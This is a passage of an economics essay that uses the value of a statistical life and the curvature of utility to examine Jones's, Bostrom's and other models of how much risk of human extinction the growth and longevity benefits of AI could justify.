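The elasticity equals gamma plus 1/v, so with v at 6 it is about 2.2 for a gamma of 2 and about 1.2 for a gamma of 1. Lashkari got his gamma of 0.3 to 0.8 by subtracting 1/v from measured elasticities of 0.5 to 1. That measured range leaves out Costa and Kahn's higher long-run figure, although he cites their study.

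If incomes doubled, a VSL of $10 million would rise to $43 million on the scale with gamma at 2, but only to between $14 million and $20 million under the measured elasticities.

An elasticity of 1.0, which two US agencies assume, implies a gamma of 5/6 when v is 6. The constant is then zero and utility is 6 · c^(1/6), which has no upper bound. An analyst who updates the VSL with an elasticity of 1.0 and then uses a gamma of 2 to value AI's benefits makes two incompatible assumptions about how fast the value of extra money falls as people get richer.

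The conflict is older than the work on AI. In *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, Kaplow (2005) pointed out that estimates of gamma from financial markets are above 1 and often much higher. They imply equally high income elasticities for the VSL, yet studies of labor and product markets put the elasticity at 0.5 to 0.6. Kaplow added that even a gamma below 1 is hard to reconcile with the evidence. A gamma of only 0.5 gives an elasticity of 0.67, because the formula adds 1/v to gamma.

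### Replies to the puzzle

One reply is that the puzzle disappears if analysts use long-run income elasticities instead of comparisons at one date. Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2022), in *Is Survival a Luxury Good?*, tested this with wage data from Taiwan, estimating the VSL separately for each year from 1982 to 1997 with more than 10,000 workers a year. The VSL rose about fivefold while household earnings rose by 60 percent, which implies an elasticity between two and five. Surveys in the Chinese city of Chengdu in 2005 and 2016 gave an elasticity of 3.0. Elasticities this high would support a gamma of 2 or more.

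But Hammitt and colleagues doubt their first result. A worker's estimated VSL depends on the job they chose, and job choices changed along with incomes. The workplace death rate fell by almost half over the period, and the workforce became older and better educated. Hammitt and colleagues therefore used the wage equations to predict a VSL for each worker, then measured how it varied with household income and personal characteristics. This lowered the estimated income elasticity to between 0.65 and 0.91, which implies a gamma of about 0.5 to 0.7. They say the American long-run estimate has the same weakness as their first result.

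The correction seriously weakens the long-run argument but doesn't settle the matter. The paper that makes the correction describes its figures as tied more closely to differences among individuals than among groups. Some of what the correction removes, such as the move to safer work, may be part of how a society comes to value safety more as it grows richer.

*The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, by Hall and Jones, offers long-run evidence that doesn't rely on wages. Americans devoted a rising share of their resources to health over half a century, and the paper argues that this was a rational response to higher incomes. As people consume more, each extra purchase adds less to their well-being, while an extra year of life becomes more enjoyable, so it makes sense to spend a growing share on staying alive. That fits a VSL that rises faster than income. But health spending may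 also have grown because medicine could do more, which makes the trend weaker evidence about gamma.

Another reply is that workers differ in ways an average doesn't show. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2009), in *Policy Relevant Heterogeneity in the Value of Statistical Life*, estimated the VSL at different points in the wage distribution and concluded that their results reconcile wage studies with the theory. Hammitt and colleagues report that the income elasticities from that study average about 1.4, falling from 2.2 in the lowest tenth of incomes to 1.2 in the highest. With v at 6, the average corresponds to a gamma of about 1.2, so the results fit the theory with a gamma slightly above 1, not with the much higher values from finance.

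The decline with income doesn't fit Jones's function, which assumes that gamma is the same at every level of consumption. A 2018 study by Masterman and Viscusi found a similar pattern across countries, with an elasticity of about 1.0 in poorer countries and 0.55 in richer ones. No study has data on people as rich as AI might make them, but if the decline continued at those incomes, gamma would be lowest at the levels of consumption that matter most in these calculations.

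The formula may also be too simple, because it treats income as given and assumes that utility depends only on consumption. Hammitt and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Evans and Smith, which shows that the elasticity can be lower than gamma if people can vary their hours and income, or if their enjoyment of consumption depends strongly enough on how much they work. A low measured elasticity would then be compatible with a gamma above 1. This is a possible solution to Kaplow's puzzle, but it doesn't show that the actual links between work and consumption are strong enough to support a gamma of 2.

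### Estimates of gamma from other choices

Defenders of a higher gamma can also point to direct evidence. Hammitt and colleagues note that estimates of risk aversion start at around 1 and many are above 5. Growiec and Prettner consider values from 0.7 to 2 and take 1.5 as realistic, citing studies of how people save and work.

The highest of these estimates can't be right for choices about survival. With gamma at 5 and v at 6, doubling a person's income would raise a VSL of $10 million to about $330 million, a far larger increase than any found in the wage studies or the surveys.

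A likely explanation is that these models use gamma to describe three things that need not have the same value: how much people dislike gambles over money, how evenly they want to spread consumption over their lives, and how quickly money loses value relative to survival. Growiec and Prettner warn that it isn't obvious how a person's wish for steady consumption relates to their caution about extinction, and they suggest models that separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. For decisions about AI, the most important of the three is how quickly money loses value relative to survival, which the elasticity of the VSL measures more directly than investment decisions do.

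### Why the dividing line at 1 matters

When gamma is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and a large enough gain in consumption can outweigh any chance of death short of certainty. Jones finds this unappealing and concentrates on values above 1, as much of economics does. Disliking that conclusion is understandable, but it isn't a way to measure gamma. The problem may be only that the function fails at levels of consumption far beyond any that economists have studied.

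The sharp distinction between bounded and unbounded utility at a gamma of 1 applies only in the limit of infinite consumption. With a gamma of 1.01, utility is bounded, but the ceiling is 106 units, and consumption would have to double a hundred times to raise utility halfway from today's 6 units to that ceiling. A tenfold rise in consumption adds about 2.3 units whether gamma is 1 or 1.01.

For finite gains, the size of gamma matters more than whether it is above or below 1. At 10 percent growth a year, consumption would rise tenfold in about 24 years and a hundredfold in about 48. The table compares the resulting gains in utility per year of life, with v held at 6.

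| Income elasticity of the VSL | Gamma | Gain at 10 times today's consumption | Gain at 100 times | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 5.5 | 30.8 | no limit |
| 1.0 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.9 | no limit |
| 1.17 | 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | no limit |
| 2.17 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |

On this scale, death is a loss of 6 units of utility. If the elasticity of marginal utility (gamma) is 0.5, a tenfold rise in consumption is worth almost as much as being alive today, and a hundredfold rise is worth five times as much. If gamma is 2, neither rise is worth more than a sixth of the value of being alive today.

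Evidence on what people pay for safety favors a gamma of about 1 or somewhat less, while uncorrected long-run comparisons and studies of other choices allow 2. Calculations for AI should therefore use both 1 and 2, and anyone who accepts the lower measured elasticities should also try 0.5. A gamma of 2 is the cautious choice because it limits how much AI's benefits can be worth. An argument about whether a given risk is acceptable should be tested with the gamma less favorable to its conclusion: 1 if it concludes that the risk is too high, and 2 if it concludes that the risk is acceptable.

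## Why a large risk cannot be priced as a multiple of a small one

At a VSL of $10 million, multiplying by the probability gives a value of $5 million for a 50 percent risk of death. But an American who consumes $40,000 a year for 40 years spends a total of $1.6 million. That person could not pay $5 million to remove the risk, and might well refuse to accept it for that amount.

The VSL is a slope, and a slope measured at one point describes a curve well only near that point. In utility terms, the loss is proportional to the risk. With v at 6, a 1 percent risk of death reduces expected utility by 0.06 units for each remaining year of life, and a 50 percent risk reduces it by fifty times as much. The difficulty comes from converting those units back into money.

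The calculations below use a gamma of 2 unless otherwise stated, so utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. They also assume that money is worth nothing to a person who has died.

### What a person would pay

Suppose someone faces a one-time risk p of dying immediately and can remove it by giving up a share s of consumption in every remaining year.

1. If they keep the risk, their expected utility is (1 − p) · 6.
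2. If they pay, they survive for certain with utility 7 − 1/(1 − s).
3. The most they would pay makes the two equal, so 1/(1 − s) = 1 + 6p.
4. Solving for the share gives s = 6p/(1 + 6p).

To avoid a 1 percent risk of death, the person would give up 5.7 percent of their consumption, close to the 6 percent that multiplication gives. For a 10 percent risk they would give up 37.5 percent, where multiplication gives 60 percent. For a 50 percent risk they would give up 75 percent, where multiplication gives an impossible 300 percent. Even to escape certain death, they would give up only six-sevenths, because living on the remaining seventh is no better than death on this scale.

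The share rises more slowly than the risk because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. Correcting for this lowers Jones's figure for removing a 1 percent risk only slightly, from $100,000 to about $94,000. For a 10 percent risk, it lowers the figure his method would give from $1 million to about $625,000.

These figures assume that people can spread the payment over the rest of their lives. Someone without savings or credit, who had to pay for the 1 percent reduction out of a single year's consumption, would give up at most 71 percent of that year's consumption, or about $28,000. So even a low-probability risk can be too large to price by simple multiplication if the person has little money available.

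### What a person would have to be paid

Now suppose the person is safe, and someone offers them a permanent rise in consumption for accepting the risk. The offer is just good enough when (1 − p) · (7 − 1/c) = 6, which gives c = (1 − p)/(1 − 7p).

To accept a 1 percent risk, a person would need 6.5 percent more consumption. They would need three times today's consumption to accept a 10 percent risk, nearly ten times for 13 percent, and 43 times for 14 percent. At a risk of 1 in 7, no amount of consumption is enough, because the best possible life is worth 7 units a year and a six-in-seven chance of it is worth 6, which the person already has.

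The same reasoning gives the ceiling for any gamma above 1:

1. The highest possible utility is v + 1/(γ − 1).
2. Unlimited wealth compensates for the risk only if (1 − p) · [v + 1/(γ − 1)] is at least v.
3. The largest risk that passes this test is 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v).

When v is 6, the ceiling is 14.3 percent if gamma is 2 and 7.7 percent if gamma is 3. Jones derives the same expression but multiplies it by a term for the ordinary growth people would have had without AI. This lowers the ceiling because people then have more to lose.

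The ceiling depends heavily on the VSL as well as on gamma. The table uses the central VSL from the wage and survey evidence and the two ends of its plausible range. It assumes consumption of $40,000 a year and 40 remaining years of life.

| VSL | Gamma 1.5 | Gamma 2 | Gamma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 52% | 35% | 21% |
| $10 million | 25% | 14% | 8% |
| $18 million | 15% | 8% | 4% |

The ceiling applies only when the compensation consists of consumption, not extra years of life.

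With a gamma of 1, there is no ceiling. The next table compares the two cases, with compensation as a multiple of today's consumption.

| Risk of death | Straight multiplication | Most they would pay, gamma 2 | Most they would pay, gamma 1 | Least they would accept, gamma 2 | Least they would accept, gamma 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 1.0006 times | 1.0006 times |
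| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 5.8% | 1.06 times | 1.06 times |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 45% | 3 times | 1.9 times |
| 50% | 300% | 75% | 95% | no amount | 403 times |

At a risk of 1 in 10,000, typical of the jobs in wage studies, every method gives the same answer, so those studies can't show which gamma is right for a 10 percent risk. The missing ceiling also matters less than it seems to, because with a gamma of 1, a 90 percent risk would require consumption to rise by a factor of about 3 followed by 23 zeros, which no economy could supply.

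### Why payment and compensation diverge

A person would pay less to remove a 10 percent risk than they would require to accept it, for two reasons. The first is that a person who accepts the risk has only a 90 percent chance of living to enjoy the extra money. The risk lowers expected utility by 0.6 units a year, so if an extra dollar always added the same utility, the person would pay 60 percent of their consumption to remove the risk but require 67 percent more consumption to accept it (0.6/0.9). The second reason is diminishing marginal utility, which lowers the 60 percent to 37.5 percent and raises the 67 percent to 200 percent.

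At this level of risk, most of the gap comes from diminishing marginal utility. The chance of dying before spending the money matters more as the risk grows, and at 50 percent it doubles the required compensation even for someone who values every dollar equally.

Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?*, identified the same two causes. She accepts money as a measure of changes in risk when the risks are small and rejects it when they are large. She also mentions an idea she credits to the economist Michael Jones-Lee, that some risk short of certain death is probably too large for any sum to compensate. The ceiling formula gives the size of that risk.

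### The dead-anyway effect

The chance of not living to spend money also affects how much people already in danger will pay to reduce that danger. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) named this the "dead-anyway" effect in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*. Someone with a fatal disease may rationally spend almost everything on a small chance of a cure, because the money would probably be useless to them otherwise.

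They illustrate this with Russian roulette. A player with one bullet in a six-chamber gun can pay to remove it, and a player with four bullets can pay to remove one of them. Both reduce their risk of dying by one in six. On the scale used here, the player with one bullet would give up half of all future consumption, and the player with four would give up two-thirds. The player with four would give up more because they still have an even chance of dying after paying, in which case the payment costs them nothing. Most people feel that removing the only bullet is worth more, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman attributed to the special appeal of certainty.

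For a small reduction in risk, the formula for the VSL includes the factor 1/(1 − p), where p is the risk of death a person already faces. A person who faces a 10 percent risk will pay 11 percent more for each unit of safety than a person who faces none. At 50 percent, they will pay twice as much. The adjustment is modest for someone who puts the danger from AI at 10 percent or less.

The "high-payment" effect, as Pratt and Zeckhauser call it, works in the opposite direction, because a person who buys a lot of safety becomes poorer. A community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to remove a risk expected to cause 0.1 deaths among its members. One person facing the whole 10 percent risk would be unlikely to pay that much.

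Either effect can be larger. Pratt and Zeckhauser modeled a group of 100 people in which one death was expected. The group would pay more in total to remove a quarter of the risk if everyone shared it equally than if one person bore all of it. The reverse was true for removing only a tenth of the risk.

One argument against governments copying the dead-anyway effect is that a dying patient's money has lost most of its value to the patient, but a public health service spends money from taxpayers who will mostly live. If people of equal wealth had to agree on a rule before learning their own risks, they would want the last dollar spent on each group to prevent the same number of deaths. This correction depends on the people who pay facing less risk than the people in danger. When everyone faces the same risk, as with extinction, everyone's money has lost value equally, so the correction doesn't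 apply.

Insurance can also remove the dead-anyway effect. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) points out that the usual explanation assumes there are no markets for annuities or life insurance. With an annuity, a person without heirs gives up their wealth at death in return for a higher income while alive, so none of it is wasted when they die. Annuities work because the wealth of customers who die pays the survivors. But in a gamble with extinction, either everybody dies or nobody does, so no insurer could offer the trade.

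### Broome's objection

The philosopher John Broome thought the problem with pricing large risks also discredited the pricing of small ones. *Trying to Value a Life* (Broome, 1978) starts from the compensation test, a standard justification for cost-benefit analysis. A project passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. No finite sum can compensate a person for immediate death if they can't leave the money to anyone, so any project that kills someone fails the test, however many people it helps. Broome agreed that this conclusion was absurd.

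People who know that a project will kill them will refuse any sum of money to allow it. Economists, following Ezra Mishan, avoided this problem by asking people what they would accept for a small risk of death, before anyone knew who would die. Broome considered this a trick. Suppose a computer has identified the people a project will kill, and their names are in a sealed box. If officials open the box, those people will refuse every offer and the project will fail. If the box stays closed, everyone will accept a small payment and the project will pass, but the same people will die. Broome also compared a project that will kill one known person with one that will kill a thousand unknown people, and Mishan's method favors the second.

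Jones-Lee replied that people care about their dependents, so money keeps some value after death. This is true for many people, but it doesn't bring the price of certain death close to the VSL. *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time* (Feldman, 1997) gives the example of a person who consumes $25,000, cares about their heirs and has a VSL of $5 million. That person would need $67.5 million added to their estate to be indifferent between living and dying. The reply also fails for extinction, which leaves no heirs.

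A better reply is that people should judge a risk before they know how it will affect them. Linnerooth quotes a 1975 paper by Milton Weinstein and colleagues, which argues that people should decide what a dialysis center is worth before anyone falls ill, when they can weigh the chance of needing treatment against everything else the money could buy. Broome would say that they accept the risk only out of ignorance. But every decision under risk involves such ignorance, and his argument is strongest when someone could remove it, as with the sealed box.

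His objection also relies on the government knowing that somebody will die, even if it doesn't know who. With AI, it isn't certain that there will be any victims. Either everyone benefits or nobody does, depending on whether the gamble succeeds. The people who accept it aren't shifting the deaths onto an unlucky few among them, although they may be imposing the risk on people who never agreed to it.

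Broome never claimed that a life has infinite value, even if no amount of money could make up for losing it. He compared money to roses. Perhaps no number of roses could make up for a day of rain, but that wouldn't make a dry day infinitely valuable. Linnerooth thought the comparison was incomplete because roses keep their value in the rain, while money loses its value to a person who is likely to die. She suggested comparing money to a rare rose that needs sunshine to survive.

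Broome's paper considers another measure, the amount of money a person would have to lose to be as badly off as if they were dead, an idea he called "conceptually staggering". Linnerooth adds that this amount is finite only if some degree of poverty or debt is as bad as death. The scale used here assumes that such a point exists, and the amount is six-sevenths of consumption. But valuing that amount at today's marginal utility of 1 understates the loss, because marginal utility averages 7 over such a large cut in consumption. Multiplying 6/7 by 7 gives the full loss of 6 units.

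In a later lecture, *How to value a person's life*, Broome (2022) argues that expected utility theory implies a 1-in-10,000 risk of death is 1/10,000 as bad as death. The compensation people demand does not rise in proportion to the risk, because the value of money to them changes as death becomes more likely. He accepts that what people pay for safety is useful evidence of how they value their lives, as long as analysts adjust for the value of money to each person. This supports using the VSL to set the utility scale and then comparing large risks in units of utility instead of adding up dollar payments.

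### Posner's discount for very small risks

Posner made the opposite adjustment, lowering the value of a life for very small risks. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), an article on lawsuits against particle colliders, sets out his reasoning. Posner started with a value of about $5 million per life, taken from wage studies. He noted that people might demand an infinite sum to face a one-in-two risk of death, so the price they put on risk doesn't rise in proportion to the probability. By the same logic, he thought, the price must fall faster than the probability when the risk is minute, perhaps to zero. He therefore used $50,000 per life for the chance that an accelerator on Long Island would destroy the Earth. He multiplied this by 6 billion people and doubled the result to allow for future generations, which gave him his $600 trillion for human extinction.

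Posner assigned the accelerator $2.1 billion in benefits and $1.7 billion in costs over ten years. He put the risk of disaster over that time at one in a million, which gave an expected loss of $500 million after discounting. The project therefore had an expected net loss of $100 million. He chose the low value per life to be cautious, since it favored the accelerator, which still failed the cost-benefit test.

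Johnson objected that "dead is dead". A peach either carries lethal bacteria or it doesn't, and a person who dies from eating it is just as dead whether the odds were one in three or one in a billion. If people demand disproportionately little money to accept minute risks, they are being irrational, and the mistake shouldn't be built into cost-benefit analysis. At $5 million per life, losing everyone then alive would cost $30 quadrillion, even without counting future people.

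Johnson is right about minute risks. Compensation rises steeply at high risks because extra wealth becomes less valuable and the person may not live to spend it. At a risk of one in a million, both effects are negligible, and multiplication is accurate to within a thousandth of 1 percent. Broome had already described the problem with analysts deferring to people who treat tiny risks as zero. A country of 50 million could expose everyone to a one-in-ten-million risk, kill five people and record no cost.

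But his explanation goes too far if it treats every departure from proportion as irrational. A person can follow expected utility theory exactly and still want three times their consumption to accept a 10 percent risk and refuse a 15 percent risk whatever the offer.

Johnson also used the example to argue that cost-benefit analysis is too fragile for such cases. He raised the accelerator's yearly benefits from $250 million to $350 million, lowered the value of a life to $35,000, and turned Posner's loss into a gain of $1.1 billion. His own correction removes much of that fragility. At $5 million per life, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction gives an expected loss of about $30 billion, ten times the higher estimate of the benefits. But the result is still sensitive to the probability. On the lowest of the estimates that Parson reported, the same calculation gives an expected loss of only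 about $600,000, far less than the benefits.

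## How much risk of extinction the benefits of AI could justify

On the utility scale built from the VSL, a person with a gamma of 2 loses 6 units a year by dying and can never gain more than 1 unit a year from extra consumption. This makes it hard to argue that growth alone could justify a serious risk of extinction. The argument is easier to make if gamma is lower or if AI might also lengthen lives. Jones calculated how much risk could be justified in two models. In one, society chooses how long to use a dangerous AI, and in the other it chooses once whether to adopt it.

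### How long to use a dangerous AI

In the simpler model, each year of using AI raises consumption at a rate g and carries a probability delta of killing everyone.

1. After T years, consumption is c = e^(g·T) times today's level, and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−delta·T).
2. Expected utility is that chance multiplied by u(c).
3. One more year of use adds growth worth g · c · u′(c) in utility and costs an expected delta · u(c).
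4. Society should stop when the two are equal, which happens when u(c)/(u′(c) · c) = g/delta. The left side is v, the value of a life-year divided by a year's consumption.

Jones assumes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent risk of human extinction each year. Under these assumptions, AI should run until a year of life is worth 10 times what a person consumes in a year. The ratio starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, at a speed that depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks.

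| Gamma | v at consumption c | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

A 33 percent risk of extinction sounds reckless, and the expected gain from taking it is small. A two-thirds chance of 10 units a year is worth 6.7 units a year, compared with the 6 people already have.

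Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up", and the result is very sensitive to them. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, AI should stop when v is 5. Since v is already 6, the best choice is never to start, even for someone with a gamma of 1. The tipping point is a yearly risk of 10/6, or about 1.7 percent. It is the same for every gamma because a single year's growth is too small for curvature to matter. A higher VSL lowers the tipping point, from 5.3 percent a year at $3 million to 0.9 percent at $18 million.

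Rich and poor people should therefore disagree about AI even if they have the same gamma. With a gamma of 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would start using AI if the yearly risk were below 4 percent. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would start only if the risk were below 0.8 percent.

### One decision to adopt or refuse

In the second model, the whole risk comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year if humanity survives. Jones also discounts the future by 1 percent a year after allowing for births. Here is the calculation for a gamma of 2, where utility is 7 − 1/c:

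1. Discounting and mortality together shrink the weight on future years by 2 percent a year. A constant 7 units a year is then worth 7/0.02 = 350 in total.
2. Without AI, the term 1/c shrinks by a further 2 percent a year as consumption grows, so it adds up to 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25. Total welfare is 350 − 25 = 325.
3. With AI, the same term adds up to only 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, and total welfare is 341.7.
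4. The gamble breaks even when (1 − risk) · 341.7 = 325, which gives a risk of 4.9 percent.

The table shows Jones's cutoffs, including a case in which AI immediately makes consumption unlimited. He uses a gamma of 1.01 in place of 1.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Unlimited consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
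| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With a gamma of 2, even unlimited wealth justifies an extinction risk of only 7.1 percent. This is half the 14.3 percent ceiling because people would have grown richer without AI. The justified risk again depends on the VSL. The 4.9 percent figure rises to 12 percent at a VSL of $3 million and falls to 2.8 percent at $18 million.

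For a gamma below 1, Jones reports only that unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. He gives no cutoffs for 10 percent growth in that range, although the lower measured elasticities of the VSL imply a gamma below 1. Extending his calculation to these gammas gives very high cutoffs, partly because he assumes that 10 percent growth continues forever. After a century of such growth, people would consume 22,000 times as much as today. In the last column below, growth instead returns to 2 percent once consumption has risen a hundredfold, which takes about 46 years.

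| Gamma | Income elasticity of the VSL | Cutoff if 10% growth never ends | Cutoff if it ends after a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | any risk short of certainty | 67% |
| 0.83 | 1.0 | 80% | 36% |
| 1 | 1.17 | 36% | 26% |
| 2 | 2.17 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

An analyst who follows two US agencies in using an income elasticity of 1.0 therefore implicitly accepts that growth alone could justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. Someone who finds that absurd can doubt the elasticity itself or doubt that it still holds for people a hundred times richer than today's Americans. The second objection seems stronger, because no wage study or survey has covered incomes close to that level.

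### What longer lives add

An AI that raised growth to 10 percent would probably also speed up medicine. Jones supposes that it halves mortality, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In the calculation above, the 7 units a year are then worth 7/0.015 = 466.7, and the term for consumption, which is subtracted, falls to 8.7. Welfare with AI is therefore 466.7 − 8.7 = 458, and the cutoff rises from 4.9 to 29 percent.

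Nearly all of this increase comes from the extra years of life. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2 percent, the cutoff would still be 26 percent. When mortality and discounting add up to 2 percent a year, a person's expected future is equivalent to 50 undiscounted years, and at 1.5 percent it is equivalent to 66.7. Risking the 50 years for a chance at 66.7 breaks even when the risk of extinction is 25 percent, whatever gamma is. This is why the cutoffs for gammas of 2 and 3 are so close once mortality falls.

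The result depends heavily on the discount rate. Jones also tries a lower rate, which raises the 50 years to 182 and the 66.7 to 2,000. With unlimited consumption and no change in mortality, this lowers the cutoff for a gamma of 2 from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because more of the future is at stake. With mortality halved, the cutoff rises to 91 percent.

Part of that 91 percent comes from people not yet born. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. He also gives a version in which the number of births each year is constant and people live for 200 years instead of 100. Without discounting, a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a risk of extinction of up to 50 percent for those longer lives.

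The cutoffs compare adopting AI now with never adopting it. Jones notes that it may be better to wait until safety work can't reduce the risk any further before doing the calculation. He also treats the drop in mortality as immediate, although new treatments would need years of trials and production before they reached most people.

### Why another model accepts almost no risk

*The Economics of p(doom)* makes the same comparison with much faster growth and finds a far lower acceptable risk. Its central case assumes growth of 30 percent a year after AI takes over the main economic decisions, on the reasoning that a fully automated economy could grow as fast as its stock of computers and robots. It also assumes 1.75 percent growth without AI and a 3 percent discount rate. At the paper's preferred gamma of 1.5, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 0.28 percent. (One passage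 gives 0.0028 percent, but the results table gives a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28 percent.) At a gamma of 2, it is about 0.001 percent.

The difference from Jones comes from the subsistence anchor, which puts today's consumption at about 47,000 times the minimum. The paper doesn't print that number, but its results reveal it:

1. With gamma at 1.5, utility is 2 − 2/√C. Write x for 1/√C at today's consumption.
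2. Welfare without AI is 2/0.03 − 2x/(0.03 + 0.00875) = 66.7 − 51.6x.
3. Welfare with AI is 2/0.03 − 2x/(0.03 + 0.15) = 66.7 − 11.1x.
4. For the cutoff to be 0.0028, x must be about 0.0046, so C is about 47,000.

The same starting value reproduces the entries for gammas of 1 and 2. At gammas of 1.5 and 2, this value makes v so high that people would gain almost nothing from growth and should refuse almost any risk.

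The next table keeps the paper's growth and discount rates and changes only the anchor. The last column assumes consumption of $40,000 a year and subsistence of $1,000.

| Gamma | Published cutoff | With v at 6 | With subsistence at $1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% | 69% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 7.8% | 1.4% |

A reader who agrees with everything else in the paper but uses an ordinary value of a statistical life would accept an extinction risk of up to 16 percent at the paper's preferred gamma. The paper's 0.28 percent figure comes from the value of life it uses as an anchor, so it shouldn't count as independent evidence that people ought to refuse small risks.

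The paper also considers delayed extinction. If AI were certain to kill everyone eventually, a planner with a gamma of 1.5 would still build it if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. With v at 6, the minimum delay falls to about 63 years. Extinction on these timescales looks tolerable only because a 3 percent discount rate gives very little weight to anyone alive two centuries from now. If the annual risk instead kept rising with consumption, the planner would never build AI.

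The same model also gives estimates of how much consumption people would give up for safety, rather than how much risk they would accept. With a gamma of 1, they would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. With a v of 6, they would still give up about 80 percent. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because the economy is growing by 30 percent a year, so an 87.5 percent cut sets consumption back about seven years. To remove a 1 percent immediate risk and another 1 percent risk after 50 years, people would give up about 25 percent of consumption.

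*The Economics of p(doom)* gives little weight to longer lives. It treats Jones's fall in mortality as equivalent to a fall in other extinction risks, such as asteroids and pandemics, and argues that those risks are tiny compared with the danger from AI. But Jones's 1 percent a year is the rate at which individuals die from all causes, mostly disease and old age. A cure for aging would greatly reduce that rate even if the risk from asteroids stayed the same.

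### The case for accepting a high risk

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the strongest case for accepting a large risk of extinction to obtain longer lives. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery on a patient who will die without it than like Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically.

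His first calculation is short:

1. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left.
2. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.
3. Launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if (1 − risk) · 1,400 is more than 40, which is true of any risk below 97 percent.

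This calculation needs neither gamma nor a value of a statistical life (VSL), because the value of a year of life cancels out if it is the same with or without AI. Even under the much weaker assumption that medical advances from AI add only 20 years of life, the break-even risk is 33 percent.

If the risk of extinction from AI is 97 percent, people can expect to live equally long whether or not it is developed, but that doesn't mean they would be willing to take the gamble. Bostrom blurs this distinction by titling a table of such figures "Acceptable AI-risk", though he concludes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

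His later models give much lower figures, mainly because they allow for waiting. If safety work reduces the risk at a steady rate r, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

where m0 is mortality before AI (1/40 a year) and m1 is mortality afterward (1/1,400). Faster safety progress lowers this threshold because each year of waiting buys more. A discount rate adds to the denominator and lowers it further. The table applies his formulas to different rates of progress. Its first row compares launching now with never launching.

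| Yearly fall in the risk | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 44% | 72% |
| 1% | 69% | 37% | 61% |
| 10% | 19% | 15% | 25% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

If the risk of extinction starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait without discounting is about nine years. If it starts at 20 percent, the best wait is about eight months. The 97 percent figure therefore applies only if waiting would not make AI any safer.

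The last column makes the strong assumption that a year of life after AI is twice as good as a year now. With a gamma of 2 and a v of 6, higher consumption could make life at most 7/6 as good as it is today, so most of the improvement would have to come from better health or something else that money can't buy. With a gamma of 1 and the same v, consumption would have to rise 403-fold to make life twice as good.

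Bostrom also allows for people valuing each extra year less than the one before. Few would accept, for example, a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. He raises the discounted, quality-adjusted length of life to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. This exponent is separate from gamma. The results change little. For an immediate launch with no discounting, the 97 percent falls to 93 percent, and the 72 percent in the last column falls to 61 percent.

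His most detailed models divide the wait into the time before developers can build superintelligence and a pause between building it and deploying it. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it directly. The best pause is then often a few months or years, and it can even be worth hurrying to build the system. He sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests improve the outcome further, provided the people in charge are willing to delay deployment when a system fails.

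These models overstate how many people would die during a short delay. To give people an average of 40 more years of life, Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of them die every year, starting now. But most people's deaths are decades away, and the actual toll of 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.76 percent of the world's population. If the formula uses the actual death rate, with risk falling by a tenth each year and no discounting, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6 percent, rather than 19 percent. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so this correction applies only to delays of a few years, but those are the delays under discussion.

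The case for speed also weakens if medicine can extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom finds that a large fall in ordinary mortality would justify waiting longer for safer AI. In his example, if age-related decline dropped by 90 percent within five years, fewer people would die during a 50-year wait after that than during a ten-year wait now. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though the best time to launch depends on it.

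### Consent, preferences and future people

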